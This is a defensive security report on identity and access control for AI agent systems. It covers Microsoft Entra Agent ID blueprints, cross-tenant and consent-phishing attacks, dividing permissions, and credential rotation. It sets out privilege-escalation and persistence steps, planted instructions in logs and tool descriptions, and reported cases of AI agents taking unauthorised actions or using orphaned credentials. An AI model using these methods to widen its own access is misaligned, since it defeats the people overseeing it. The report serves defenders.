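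Microsoft recommends using a managed identity as the blueprint's credential. But if a code sandbox can get that identity's token from the metadata service, it can use the token to start the exchanges.

### Up to 250 agents for one blueprint

An ordinary application has one service principal in each tenant where it runs. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities per tenant, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a three-post series from a company that sells security products.

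Suppose a supplier has customers in three tenants. If it provides an ordinary application, an attacker who steals the application's credential can act as three service principals. If it provides a blueprint and every tenant has the maximum number of agents, an attacker who steals the blueprint's credential can act as up to 1,503 identities: 3 blueprint principals, 750 agent identities and up to 750 agent users.

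Microsoft applies the limit to other companies' management platforms when they create agents on their own authority, but exempts Foundry, Copilot Studio and calls made with a user's delegated authority, so some blueprints can exceed it. Silverfort, which sells identity security products, reports in *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* that just over half of its customers' tenants use agent identities, and that almost half of those have more than 100. It doesn't report how many agents share each blueprint.

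The number of agents may matter less than how much their permissions differ. If 250 sales assistants can all read the same product catalogue, an attacker who steals their shared credential gains little more than one who steals a single assistant's token. But if one agent on the blueprint reads mail, another changes customer records and a third resets passwords, an attacker with the shared credential can do all three. In a graph of the system, the blueprint has an arrow to every agent it authenticates, in every tenant.

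Agents can also share permissions through the blueprint. An administrator can grant a permission once, to the blueprint principal, and every agent identity in the tenant, including those created later, inherits it if the blueprint's settings allow. Entra adds inherited permissions when it issues a token, so they don't appear among the permissions granted directly to the agent. Semperis found that the beta version of Microsoft's API listed them separately but the stable version did not. An audit tool that uses the stable version could therefore report far fewer permissions than an agent's tokens carry.

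### Datadog's attack across two tenants

In June 2026, Datadog Security Labs demonstrated how an attacker could use a blueprint to move from one tenant to another. In its scenario, a parent company publishes a blueprint called People Team Agents, and a subsidiary with its own tenant has created one agent from it. The agent helps employees who are locked out of their accounts. It can set a temporary access pass, a short-lived code that lets someone sign in without their password or second factor.

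The attack has six stages:

1. The attacker has already taken over an account in the parent's tenant with the Agent ID Administrator role, which manages agents. The attacker uses it to add a new secret to the blueprint.
2. The blueprint has no agents in the parent's tenant, so the attacker looks for other tenants. A guest account in the parent's directory reveals the subsidiary's domain name, and a public Microsoft web page gives the matching tenant ID.
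3. The new secret also works in the subsidiary's tenant. The attacker logs in there as the blueprint principal and lists the agents that belong to the blueprint.
4. Through the two exchanges, the attacker gets a token for the agent that sets temporary access passes.
5. The attacker uses the agent's permissions to list the subsidiary's users, finds one named "globaladmin", and sets a pass on that account that lasts eight hours.
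6. The attacker signs in with the pass. The account has the Global Administrator role, which gives full control of the subsidiary's tenant.

This attack required four conditions. The attacker had an account that could add a credential to the blueprint, and an administrator at the subsidiary had consented to that blueprint. One of its agents had a permission that could be used to take over people's accounts, and the subsidiary let administrators sign in with a temporary access pass. If any of these had been missing, the attack would have failed, though a different agent permission might have caused other damage.

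The attack didn't require a flaw in Entra or any formal link between the two tenants beyond the consent. Datadog built the scenario itself and does not report a real intrusion through a blueprint.

The secret that Datadog added was valid for almost 15 months. The subsidiary couldn't see it, because a blueprint's credentials appear only in the tenant that published the blueprint, as Datadog Security Labs explains in the last post of the series. The subsidiary's sign-in logs could show that the blueprint had logged in with a secret, but only after the attacker had used it. The subsidiary could have reduced the agent's permissions or removed the blueprint, but it couldn't remove the secret. An administrator at the parent company might also overlook the danger, because a blueprint with no agents in the local tenant looks unimportant. Datadog advises companies to consider making their own copy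 of an outside blueprint so that they control its credentials.

### The Midnight Blizzard intrusion

Datadog compares its demonstration to Midnight Blizzard's intrusion at Microsoft, which the company detected on 12 January 2024. The Russian hackers sprayed passwords at a small number of accounts, making few attempts on each to avoid notice. They got in through an account without multi-factor authentication in an old test tenant.

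From there, the hackers took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. Microsoft says they compromised the application but doesn't explain how. Robbins (2024), in *Microsoft Breach*, interprets this to mean that they added a new credential to its application object. If he is right, Datadog later used the same technique on a blueprint instead of an ordinary application.

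The hackers then created more applications, along with a new user account in the corporate environment to consent to them. They used the old test application to grant the new applications a role that gives access to mailboxes, then targeted corporate email accounts. Robbins told The Stack that one permission lets an application grant permissions without the consent process. If the test application had it, he said, it could have given itself full control of Microsoft's corporate tenant.

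The stolen email included correspondence with US federal agencies. An emergency directive that CISA (2024) announced in April required the agencies to analyse the stolen messages, reset compromised credentials and secure their privileged Azure accounts.

The intrusion predates Entra Agent ID and involved no AI agents. But unlike Datadog's demonstration, it is evidence that real attackers use an application in a neglected tenant to get into a valuable one. It also suggests that the limit of 250 is not the main danger, because the attackers needed only one old application with too much access.

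### An agent role that reached other service principals

The Agent ID Administrator role used to grant more access than Microsoft documented. It was supposed to manage only agents and related objects, but in February 2026 Silverfort found that anyone with the role could become the owner of service principals unrelated to agents. Because an owner can add credentials, that person could then add a secret to the service principal and log in as it.

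In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user with only this role took over a service principal that had the Global Administrator role. The method worked on service principals but not on application objects. Silverfort thinks Microsoft gave the role permission to change the owners of agent identities, and that Entra failed to check whether the service principal was an agent. Such a gap can arise when a new type of object, here the agent identity, extends an old one, the service principal.

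Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed it on 26 March and finished rolling out a fix on 9 April 2026.

Probably few organisations were exposed, because Silverfort saw little use of the role among its customers. Those that did use it probably had a privileged service principal for an attacker to take over, since about 99% of the customers' tenants had at least one. Some administrators may have assigned the role too freely because Entra's administration pages did not mark it as privileged, although the documentation did.

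The fix did not change the role's power over blueprints. Datadog's demonstration, which took place in May, relied on that power.

### The case for the design

Keeping the credential on the blueprint blocks a method attackers have used against ordinary applications. An attacker with the right permissions in a tenant can often add a secret directly to an application's service principal there, without changing the application object. Agent identities, blueprint principals and agent users don't accept credentials. Compass Security, which tested Entra Agent ID over about two weeks in 2026, couldn't add a credential to a blueprint principal or an agent identity.

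The design also gives administrators fewer credentials to manage. Without it, a company with 250 agents would have at least 250 credentials to store and replace, and might be tempted to let agents share accounts to save work. Microsoft recommends a unique identity for each agent and argues that the blueprint makes this manageable. Administrators can also disable every agent on a blueprint at once.

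Compass Security's tests of which roles, owners and permissions could change agent objects give some further support. Only 60 of the roughly 460 tests succeeded. The older Application Administrator and Cloud Application Administrator roles, which many companies already assign, had no control over agent objects. A company that adopts Entra Agent ID therefore doesn't automatically give control of its agents to everyone who manages its applications.

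Microsoft's other main safeguard is a list of privileges that agents can't have. Microsoft reasons that many powerful functions were designed for careful human administrators, while an agent might delete users or change security settings unexpectedly. It therefore bars agents from roles such as Global Administrator and User Administrator, and from dozens of permissions in Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for the directory and for Microsoft's office products. Administrators can't override these restrictions by consenting.

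Microsoft says the barred permissions include the one Robbins discussed in connection with Midnight Blizzard. An attacker who took over a blueprint today could not use that permission through one of its agents.

### What agents can still be allowed to do

Compass Security tried to grant an agent identity 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most of the 944 are presumably harmless, but Compass considers six dangerous, and some of those give an agent much the same power as a permission that Microsoft bars. Datadog's demonstration used another such permission.

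| Power | Permission that Microsoft bars | Permission that researchers could grant |
|---|---|---|
| Add credentials to applications | Application.ReadWrite.All | Application.ReadUpdate.All |
| Assign directory roles | RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory | RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory |
| Change how users sign in | UserAuthenticationMethod.ReadWrite.All | UserAuthMethod-TAP.ReadWrite.All |

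An agent that can't hold the Global Administrator role can therefore still assign it to another account. Compass Security demonstrated this using an account that owned a blueprint. They added a secret to the blueprint, used the two exchanges to get a token for an agent with permission to assign directory roles, and then made the account a Global Administrator with that token.

The owner of a blueprint may well be a developer with few other privileges, and an administrator can configure a tenant to let any user create one. If the blueprint's agents later receive powerful permissions, the developer's account becomes a way to reach all of those agents, but the account itself shows no change that would warn an administrator.

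The restrictions on roles have similar gaps. Microsoft writes that agents can receive only lower-privileged roles, such as a reader role, but its list of permitted roles includes Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and AI Administrator. Semperis also assigned agent users 3 of the 32 roles that Entra marks as privileged, including AI Administrator, although Microsoft's documentation ruled this out.

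AI Administrator is an especially risky role to give an agent. Compass Security found that holders of the role can add credentials to a blueprint. An agent with this role could presumably add a secret to a blueprint other than its own and then act as any of that blueprint's agents, though Compass does not report trying this.

Compass found no restrictions on the roles an agent identity could receive for cloud resources such as virtual machines and databases. The roles included Owner, which gives full control of a resource.

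### A blueprint supplied by the attacker

An attacker can also persuade a victim to accept a malicious blueprint. Compass Security demonstrated this with a form of consent phishing, which tricks someone into approving access for an application. The attacker creates a blueprint with an attractive name and sends an administrator at another organisation a link to Microsoft's real consent page. If the administrator approves, Entra creates a blueprint principal in that organisation's tenant and grants it the permissions the blueprint requested.

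The blueprint principal can't use most of these permissions itself, but it can create agent identities, and the attacker has set up the blueprint so that those identities inherit the permissions. The attacker finds the name of one real user in the victim's tenant, then creates an agent there and lists that user as its sponsor, the person accountable for it. In the demonstration, the agent inherited Application.ReadUpdate.All and used it to add a secret to one of the victim's existing applications.

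Microsoft automatically gives a blueprint principal permission to create agents and doesn't let anyone revoke it, so the victim can only stop it from creating agents by disabling the principal or removing it from the tenant. An administrator reviewing a blueprint for approval therefore has to consider agents that don't exist yet. Removing the blueprint afterwards would not remove the secret the attacker had added to the other application.

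### How far the safeguards hold

Neither Datadog nor Compass Security found a way around the rule that only blueprints can have credentials. The rule stops attackers from adding a secret to an individual agent, but it makes the blueprint a more valuable target. The list of barred privileges did not prevent a takeover of the whole tenant, because each company found a permission not on the list that was enough to take it over.

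These results may go out of date because, as Compass warns, the product is changing quickly. Compass also did not test Conditional Access, which can block sign-ins based on factors such as location or risk, and a strict rule might have stopped some of the attacks. Microsoft says it will keep revising what agents may do, and it could bar the permissions the researchers used. Datadog reported on 6 July that the permission from its demonstration was still available. Revisions can also loosen the limits. Microsoft's documentation once ruled out custom roles for agents but allowed them by November 2026.

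A company can reduce its exposure by putting agents with very different permissions on different blueprints. Microsoft recommends separate blueprints, or at least separate credentials, for development, testing and production. In the invoice system, the payments agent and the accounting tool server could each have its own blueprint. An attacker who stole a blueprint credential from the document reader could then act as the document reader and any agents that shared its blueprint, but could not get a token for the payments agent.

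## How should permissions be divided between components?

Once no component can log in as another, an attacker who takes over one component is limited by its permissions and by which other components accept its calls. An administrator can divide the permissions in seven steps: list the calls, give each component its own identity, grant named actions on named resources, restrict who may call whom, set an outer limit on permissions, test that forbidden calls fail, and remove unused grants.

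### List the calls

The six components of the invoice system could form 30 pairs of caller and receiver. The system uses only nine of them, so calls between the other 21 pairs should never occur.

An administrator can take the list from design documents or from the logs of a test run. Design documents are quicker to read but often omit calls that a developer added later. Logs record the calls that were actually made, but a two-week test will miss a job that runs only at the end of the year.

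NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on early agent deployments, warns that an agent with broad access may try unexpected tools or data on the way to its goal. The list should therefore contain only the calls the company is willing to allow, which may be fewer than the agent would try to make.

### Give each component its own identity

If each component of the invoice system has its own account, the company needs six accounts instead of one, or 18 if it also separates development, testing and production. Each account needs an owner and a credential that somebody maintains. Identical copies of the document reader can reasonably share an account, because an attacker who controls one copy gains no new permissions from another. The code sandbox shouldn't share an account with any other component, because it runs code written by a model.

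A company that replaces the default service agent on Google's Agent Runtime with its own service account can choose the permissions, but it must work out which ones the agent needs, and the agent fails if one is missing. Google's Agent Identity removes some of this work.

According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, a new Agent Identity starts with access to language models and to the agent's own logs, sessions and memories. Customers can create the identity before deploying code, so they can set the right permissions before the agent makes its first request. An Agent Identity can't hold three older storage roles, so an agent that relied on one of them needs a different grant.

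Google suggests granting common permissions, such as the right to write logs, to all agents in a project at once, and granting access to data one agent at a time. The group grant saves work, but it also covers agents added later. Google's example of a group grant includes a role that covers sessions and memory. A role granted on a project normally applies to everything in it, so a company that copies the example should check whether it lets one agent read another's memory.

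### Grant named actions on named resources

The invoice system needs 15 permissions, and each belongs to one component.

| Component | Permissions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Read the invoice mailbox; add invoice records to the memory store | 2 |
| Payments agent | Read payment details in the memory store; match purchase orders; schedule payments | 3 |
| Memory store | Load records from its storage bucket; save records there | 2 |
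| Orchestrator | Call the document reader; call the code sandbox; call the payments agent; read suppliers' earlier invoices | 4 |
| Code sandbox | Read line items in the memory store | 1 |
| Accounting tool server | Record outcomes in the memory store; look up purchase orders; enter payments | 3 |

If the components share an account, an attacker who takes over any of them gets all 15 permissions. With separate identities, the attacker gets (2 + 3 + 2 + 4 + 1 + 3) / 6 = 2.5 on average, before counting indirect paths. This average assumes that all six components are equally likely to be compromised, but the document reader and the code sandbox are probably the most exposed, because one reads text from strangers and the other runs model-written code. Together they have only three permissions.

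Counting permissions is a rough measure of risk, because entering a payment can do far more damage than reading a line item. Sometimes an extra permission makes the system safer. For example, the payments agent would need a sixteenth permission to get bank account numbers from a protected supplier record.

Administrators can grant a ready-made role or write their own. A ready-made role is quick to assign, and the cloud provider keeps it up to date, but it usually includes permissions the component doesn't need. A custom role can grant exactly the permissions the component needs, but somebody has to edit it whenever the component changes.

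Narrow permissions also cause failures. If a developer gives the payments agent a new task and forgets the matching permission, the overnight run stops with nobody there to fix it. The agent could ask a person for more access, but NIST warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. It is safer to find missing permissions in a test environment and keep requests to people for rare cases.

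### Restrict who may call whom

A component that can call another can often use some of the other component's permissions. In the worst case, every component does whatever an authorised caller asks. For that case, the third column of the table below gives the combined permissions of each component and every component it can call, directly or through others. The last column gives the combined permissions if an administrator also lets every component call every other.

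| Component taken over | Its own permissions | With the calls it needs | With a right to call everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Code sandbox | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Document reader | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| Accounting tool server | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Payments agent | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Orchestrator | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| Average | 2.5 | 6.2 | 15 |

One broad right to call other components therefore undoes most of the benefit of separate identities. The logs still show which component made each call, and a component that checks incoming requests can still refuse an unusual one, but an attacker can try to use all 15 permissions from anywhere in the system. Even if only the document reader gets the broad right, the number of permissions an attacker can try to use from it rises from 4 to 15, and the average across components rises from 6.2 to 8.

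Administrators grant broad rights because they are convenient. If an orchestrator needs to call three components, an administrator can write one line that lets it call any component in the project, instead of a separate line for each. The AgentCore toolkit's default role had a similar line covering a whole AWS account.

The orchestrator's total is 15 even without the broad right, so it should have the strongest protection. The payments agent shouldn't rely on the orchestrator's instructions alone, and can require a matching purchase order before scheduling a payment. The totals also don't count influence through stored data, such as a false bank account number in the memory store.

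An administrator can enforce these limits in the caller's permissions, in a list of accepted callers at the receiver, or in both. Using both catches a mistake in either one, but the administrator must then update two places whenever a component is added.

In plain words, the invoice system's policy might change like this:

| Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|
| Any component may call any other. | The orchestrator may call the document reader, the code sandbox and the payments agent. Only the payments agent may call the accounting tool server. |
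| Any component may read and write the memory store. | The document reader may add invoice records but not read or change existing ones. The code sandbox may read line items and nothing else. Each other component may use only the records its task needs. |
| The payments agent may use every tool on the accounting tool server. | The payments agent may match purchase orders and schedule payments. It may not add suppliers or export the ledger. |
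| No rule about permissions themselves. | No component may create credentials or change anyone's permissions, including its own. |

### Gateways

Keeping every receiver's list of callers correct becomes hard with more than a few agents. A gateway is a program that sits between agents and the components they call. It checks each caller's identity and request against a central policy before passing the call on.

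Hemrajani, in *What's new in IAM*, describes Google Cloud's Agent Gateway as a central route for all connections between agents and from agents to tools. Customers can use it to stop agents from reaching unapproved outside services. An add-on can base its decisions on the agent's identity and on details of the Model Context Protocol request, such as the requested tool. Google announced the add-on as a preview at its Next '26 conference. It also promised another kind of policy that could require a person's approval for sensitive actions.

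Podala Narasimha's design for Kubernetes centres on a gateway. The gateway checks callers and records a fingerprint of each tool's description when the company approves the tool. If the supplier later changes the description, perhaps to slip in instructions for the model, the gateway blocks the tool server until somebody has reviewed it.

Podala Narasimha's design keeps agents from bypassing the gateway by blocking all their network connections except those to the gateway, the language model and DNS. A gateway adds delay to every call, and the whole system stops if the gateway fails. A gateway that exchanges tokens for the agents, as this one does, also becomes a valuable target.

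### Set an outer limit

Permissions accumulate over the years, and eventually somebody grants one by mistake. An outer limit blocks certain access no matter what permissions an identity has been granted. Google Cloud has two kinds of outer limit, principal access boundaries and deny policies. It checks the boundaries first, then the deny policies, and finally the allow policies that grant access, according to its *IAM policy types*.

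A deny policy is attached to a resource, such as a project or a whole organisation, and lists permissions that certain identities may not use there. It suits a short list of dangerous actions that no agent should take, but it doesn't block anything its author forgot to include. According to its comment, one example policy in Google's documentation for agent identities stops agents from creating or deleting storage buckets, but the policy actually lists the permissions for creating roles and deleting buckets, so an agent with permission to create buckets could still create them.

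Administrators attach a principal access boundary to identities instead. It lists the resources on which those identities may use their permissions, but doesn't grant any access itself. Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies* explains that an identity without a boundary can access any Google Cloud resource, even in another organisation, if somebody there grants it a role. The invoice company could limit its six accounts to the invoice project. If an administrator later gave the payments agent a role on the payroll project by mistake, Google Cloud would refuse the agent's requests there.

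Boundaries have several properties that can catch an administrator out:

- They add up. If an identity has two boundaries, it may use resources that either one lists, so adding a second never makes the limit tighter. Removing the only boundary makes every resource eligible again.
- They list projects, folders and organisations, not individual buckets. The Vertex AI service agent could read every bucket in the customer's project, and a boundary around that project would not have stopped it.
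- They block only certain permissions. Google adds more in numbered versions, and customers have to update their boundaries to benefit. A setting does this automatically, but Google advises against it because a new version might suddenly cut off access that a program needs.
- They refuse access when Google Cloud can't evaluate them. This is the safe choice, but a new identity may get refusals until its details have spread through Google's systems.

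Companies can apply one boundary to all the service accounts and agent identities in a project. This makes a boundary easier to maintain than 15 separate grants, and a good starting point for a company that hasn't yet worked out what each agent needs.

### Test that forbidden calls fail

Most software tests check that legitimate calls work, so they don't detect permissions that are too broad. Administrators therefore also need to attempt the calls that should fail. Six identities and 15 permissions give 90 combinations, of which 15 should succeed and 75 should fail. A script can try them all in a few minutes and run again after every change. It should run in a copy of the system, because a forbidden call that succeeds in the real one could send an actual payment.

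A test shows that an access control works only if that control caused the refusal, since a request can also fail because of a misspelt name or a server that is down. In a good example from Xebia's *Demonstrating Google Principal Access Boundaries with Terraform*, a service account from one business unit tried to read another unit's storage bucket. The account had permission to read the bucket, so the principal access boundary was the only control that could block it. Google Cloud refused the request, and the error message named the boundary as the reason.

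When several controls block the same call, a test of the whole system can't show whether each one works. Podala Narasimha proposes switching off the outer controls one at a time and checking that the next one still prevents the harm. This takes longer and belongs in a test environment, but without it a company may believe it has three working controls when it has only one.

### Remove unused grants

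A component's permissions tend to grow because a missing permission causes a visible failure, while an unnecessary one doesn't cause a failure. Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance on AI agents describes a fictional company that gives its procurement agent broad access to contracts, email and financial systems, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the procurement agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm.

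An administrator can find unused grants by comparing each identity's permissions with its logs. Removing everything a component hasn't used for 30 days will break quarterly and annual jobs, but waiting 13 months leaves permissions from cancelled experiments available to attackers for over a year. As a compromise, the administrator can use a deny policy to block a doubtful permission for a few weeks, then delete the grant if nothing breaks or lift the block immediately if something does.

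Unused identities need removing too. If the invoice company stops using the code sandbox, it should delete both the sandbox's account and the orchestrator's permission to call it. NIST points out that even an agent with narrow permissions may find and use orphaned credentials, which no longer have an owner.

### A framework for Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha's framework, published in October 2026, combines most of these steps. It assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent, so none of its protections depend on the model behaving well.

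The identity layer relies on separate ServiceAccounts. The team that runs the platform should control the link between a ServiceAccount and its cloud permissions, because an agent that can edit objects in its own namespace might otherwise edit that link and give itself wider access. An agent working for a user can make Kubernetes requests in that user's name. Kubernetes then applies the user's permissions and logs both the agent's and the user's identities. A separate rule limits which users the agent may act for.

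The next layer limits each agent to its own namespaces and makes its access read-only by default. Podala Narasimha altogether excludes reading secrets, requesting ServiceAccount tokens, running commands inside other Pods, and changing permission rules, because each leads directly to greater privileges.

Kubernetes' ordinary permissions can let an agent change how many copies of a program are running, but they can't stop it from setting the number to zero. The framework therefore adds a rule to the Kubernetes API server, which receives every request to change the cluster. The rule rejects dangerous changes requested by agents, even if an attacker steals a token and bypasses the gateway.

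To evaluate the framework, Podala Narasimha lists ten threats, judges which layers help against each, and walks through four scenarios. In one, an attacker plants an instruction in a log for agents to shut down a company's checkout service. The agent that reads logs cannot change anything and passes the text on as quoted data. If the planning agent follows the instruction anyway, the gateway blocks the call. If the gateway is misconfigured, the API server rejects the change.

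The sample rule for the API server would not do this. It applies only to ServiceAccounts in the agents' namespace, but in this architecture a tool server in a different namespace makes the change. The paper's description of the architecture calls for rules that cover tool servers too, so the mistake is in the example, not the design. The layer-by-layer test that Podala Narasimha proposes would have found it.

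Podala Narasimha reports no figures for how many attacks the framework stops, how much it slows agents down or how many approvals people would have to give, and leaves those experiments to future work. The framework is a useful checklist of controls, most of which are well established individually, but nobody has yet shown how well they work together against a determined attacker.

### What national cyber agencies ask for

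Government guidance broadly agrees with this procedure. The most detailed is the joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. On the identities of components, the agencies recommend that:

- each agent has a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates
- agents use mutual TLS for every call to another agent or a service
- the organisation keeps a registry of approved agents, refuses any agent or key that isn't in it, and regularly compares it with the agents actually running
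- developers separate roles such as orchestrator, reader and actuator, the last being a component that carries out changes
- no agent can change its own privileges, or delegate without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted it
- a central service checks identity and permission on each request

The agencies illustrate the last point with a support system that checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over its scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on the old permission decisions. This lets the attacker reach account management and then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

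Mutual TLS doesn't ensure non-repudiation by itself, though the agencies expect it to. Neither side keeps a signed copy of the request, so a caller could later deny having made it. The agencies' separate advice to sign commands comes closer to preventing this.

The guidance also recommends using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers overnight with no person involved does not fit that description well, however carefully the company divides the permissions. Under this guidance, a clerk should approve the payments.

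Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed with interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC also wants each agent to have a unique identity and only the permissions its task requires. When assessing potential damage, the NCSC counts every credential an agent can access, including sessions that are already logged in. An administrator who lists only the permissions of the agent's own account will miss these other credentials.

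The NCSC also suggests using a proxy that adds the credential to a request after it leaves the agent. The agent never sees the credential, so it can't leak it. An attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the proxy, so the credential's permissions need to be as narrow as they would be if the agent held it.

Neither set of recommendations comes with measurements of how much each control helps, and both are likely to change. The NCSC plans to replace its advice with formal guidance. In the United States, NIST's cybersecurity centre is still collecting comments on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre has so far released a summary of the comments but no finished guide.

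## How much do short lifetimes, rotation and token binding help?

Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can do with a stolen credential, a short lifetime limits how long they can use it, and binding limits where. Short lifetimes and binding work well against an attacker who copies a credential and uses it elsewhere, but much less well against one who stays inside the compromised component.

### The time a thief gains

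Suppose a company replaces a credential every *T* days and a thief copies it at a random moment. Let *t* be the credential's age at that moment, with every age from 0 to *T* equally likely. The thief has *T* − *t* days left to use it, and the average is

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (*T* − *t*) d*t* = *T*/2

| Credential | Lifetime | Mean time left for the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Secret replaced every quarter | 90 days | 45 days |
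| Certificate replaced daily | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Typical access token | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| The payments agent's token, decoded earlier | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

Replacing a 90-day secret with one-hour tokens therefore cuts the thief's average time by a factor of 2,160.

Short lifetimes help even more if the thief is slow. Google Cloud points out that attackers may need days or weeks to discover a leaked key. If a credential lasts *T* days and a thief finds it *d* days after it leaks, the chance that it still works is (*T* − *d*)/*T*, or zero if *d* is greater than *T*. After two weeks, the chance is 84% for a 90-day secret, 53% for a 30-day secret and zero for a one-hour token.

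Many leaks don't fit these assumptions. A developer is most likely to paste a key into a file when the key is new, which leaves a thief almost all of *T* to use it. Thieves can also be quick. Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports in *Leaked and Still Live* that it put decoy AWS keys in public repositories on three code-sharing sites as a test. Within an hour, outsiders had used the key on GitHub 43 times and the one on GitLab twice. Nobody used the one on Bitbucket in 48 hours. Some of the 43 uses probably came from researchers who scan GitHub for leaks, but a thief could have been just as fast.

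The calculation also assumes that the company replaces the credential. In August 2026, Truffle Security rechecked 10,616 AWS keys that had leaked publicly over the previous four years and found that 88% still worked (*768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*). Among the 2,903 working keys whose creation dates Truffle could see, the median age was five years. This overstates the age of a typical key because it excludes keys that their owners had already deleted. Many of the accounts seem to be abandoned experiments, since the median spending that Truffle could see was three cents a month. But 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's AWS account.

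### Attackers who outlast the lifetime

An attacker who can run code in a component can get a new token whenever the old one expires. If the attacker controls the component for three days, they have access for three days plus whatever time remains on the last token they copied. Cutting the token lifetime from an hour to ten minutes shortens only the access they keep after losing control of the component.

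An attacker can also add a second credential, as Datadog's researchers did to a blueprint, and keep access after the company replaces the original. Real intruders use similar methods on AWS. The security company Rapid7 lists creating or modifying users among the most common ways they keep access, and Datadog Security Labs describes intrusions in which attackers created several users with administrative permissions. Anyone rotating a credential after a theft therefore also needs to look for credentials and accounts that nobody in the company created.

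Finally, an automated attack can finish before a short-lived token expires. Mitigant's attack on AgentCore took less than a minute. A thief who copies a ten-minute token at a random moment has a 90% chance of getting at least a minute's use from it, which is plenty to schedule a payment. A company could issue tokens that last only a few seconds, but its components would constantly need new ones, and small differences between computers' clocks would cause valid requests to fail.

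### Replacing a credential without an outage

With two overlapping credentials, an administrator can replace one while the program keeps running. Google Cloud and AWS recommend similar procedures, which combine into six steps:

1. Create a second credential for the same identity. The old one continues to work.
2. Distribute the new credential to every program that uses the identity.
3. Confirm that the programs are using it. AWS shows when each access key was last used, so an administrator can check that nothing still depends on the old one.
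4. Disable the old credential, but don't delete it yet. AWS recommends this order because an administrator can quickly enable the key again if something breaks.
5. Watch for failures. A week may be enough for the invoice system's nightly run, but not for a job that runs once a month.
6. Delete the old credential.

The overlap slightly lengthens each credential's life. If a company creates a new key every 90 days and keeps the old one working for another week, each key is valid for 97 days, and a thief can use it for 48.5 days on average. A company that knows somebody has stolen the old key should disable it immediately, even if some programs stop working.

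Google Cloud recommends replacing service account keys at least every 90 days. Most organisations in the SANS survey miss that interval for more than half of their credentials. Administrators could enforce it by creating keys that expire automatically, but Google advises against this because any program whose key isn't replaced in time will stop working.

Google also advises against keeping service account keys in Secret Manager, its product for storing secrets. A program needs an identity that Google recognises before it can open Secret Manager, and it could use that identity to reach other Google Cloud services without a key.

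### How rotation goes wrong

Developers often replace a leaked secret in the file without revoking it. Truffle Security found more than 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket in autumn 2025 and notified users and partners. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. Most developers had done nothing, and in a third of the repositories with working secrets, a developer had only overwritten the secret in the current version of the file, leaving it in the repository's history.

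Automation can prevent this mistake. Truffle built a workflow that checks each code change for GitHub tokens and cancels any it finds. In a demonstration, the workflow cancelled a token 12 seconds after a developer uploaded it.

Rotation also fails when the inventory is incomplete, because nobody replaces a credential that isn't on the list. A CISA contractor leaked a GitHub repository containing privileged AWS keys for three of the agency's accounts, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious AI skills, compromised npm packages, and 100+ intentionally vulnerable AWS environments*. The repository went offline on 18 May 2026, about six months after its creation, but the AWS keys worked for another 48 hours. A GitHub key from the same leak worked until 21 May, and other tokens were still active that day, according to *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported*.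 CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data.

A leak like this can involve half a dozen suppliers, each with its own way of cancelling credentials. A company needs a rotation plan that covers all of them, not just its main cloud provider. For the invoice system, the plan would include the mailbox and the accounting software as well as the six components' own accounts.

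A program that caches a secret can fail after a successful rotation. If the payments agent reads its secret only when it starts, it will keep using the old one after an administrator changes the configuration, then fail when the administrator disables the old secret. Similarly, AWS's command-line tool caches temporary credentials until they expire. If an administrator revokes them early, the tool may keep sending them until somebody clears its cache.

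An access token can also keep working after the secret used to get it has been replaced. Suppose a thief uses the payments agent's client secret to get a one-hour access token. If the company replaces the secret five minutes later, the thief can't get another token but can use the existing one for 55 more minutes, unless the tool server checks with the identity provider on each request.

The remaining time can be much longer on AWS, where temporary credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. Datadog has seen intruders use stolen long-lived keys to generate temporary credentials. To stop a thief from using these credentials, an administrator must also change the permissions of the user or role behind them.

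### Why revocation can lag

When an administrator revokes a credential, the change has to reach every server that might accept the credential. AWS calls this eventual consistency, and its *Troubleshoot IAM* advises customers to verify that a change has spread before their live systems rely on it.

Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* explains that AWS displays a permission change immediately but takes about four seconds to enforce it. During that delay, an attacker's program can repeatedly check for new restrictions and remove each one before it takes effect. The restriction appears to the administrator to have worked, but it is gone a moment later.

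Agavriloae reported the problem to AWS, which fixed one version of it, so an attacker can no longer use a deleted access key to create a new one. The other versions still worked when Agavriloae published the research.

The technique requires an identity that can change permissions or create other identities. Under the invoice system's corrected policy, no component can do either. An attacker who stole the payments agent's credential would therefore gain only about four more seconds of access, although that could be enough for one more payment.

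Agavriloae, who works for the security company OFFENSAI, also released a tool that automates the technique. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* describes nearly a dozen attempts to remove the tool's access after a tester gave it full administrative permissions. Deactivating its key, deleting its role and attaching AWS's policies for compromised identities all failed. A fast script sometimes interrupted the tool, but Sonrai doubts this would work reliably against other programs. The tester had helped improve the tool before its release, so an ordinary intruder's program might be easier to stop.

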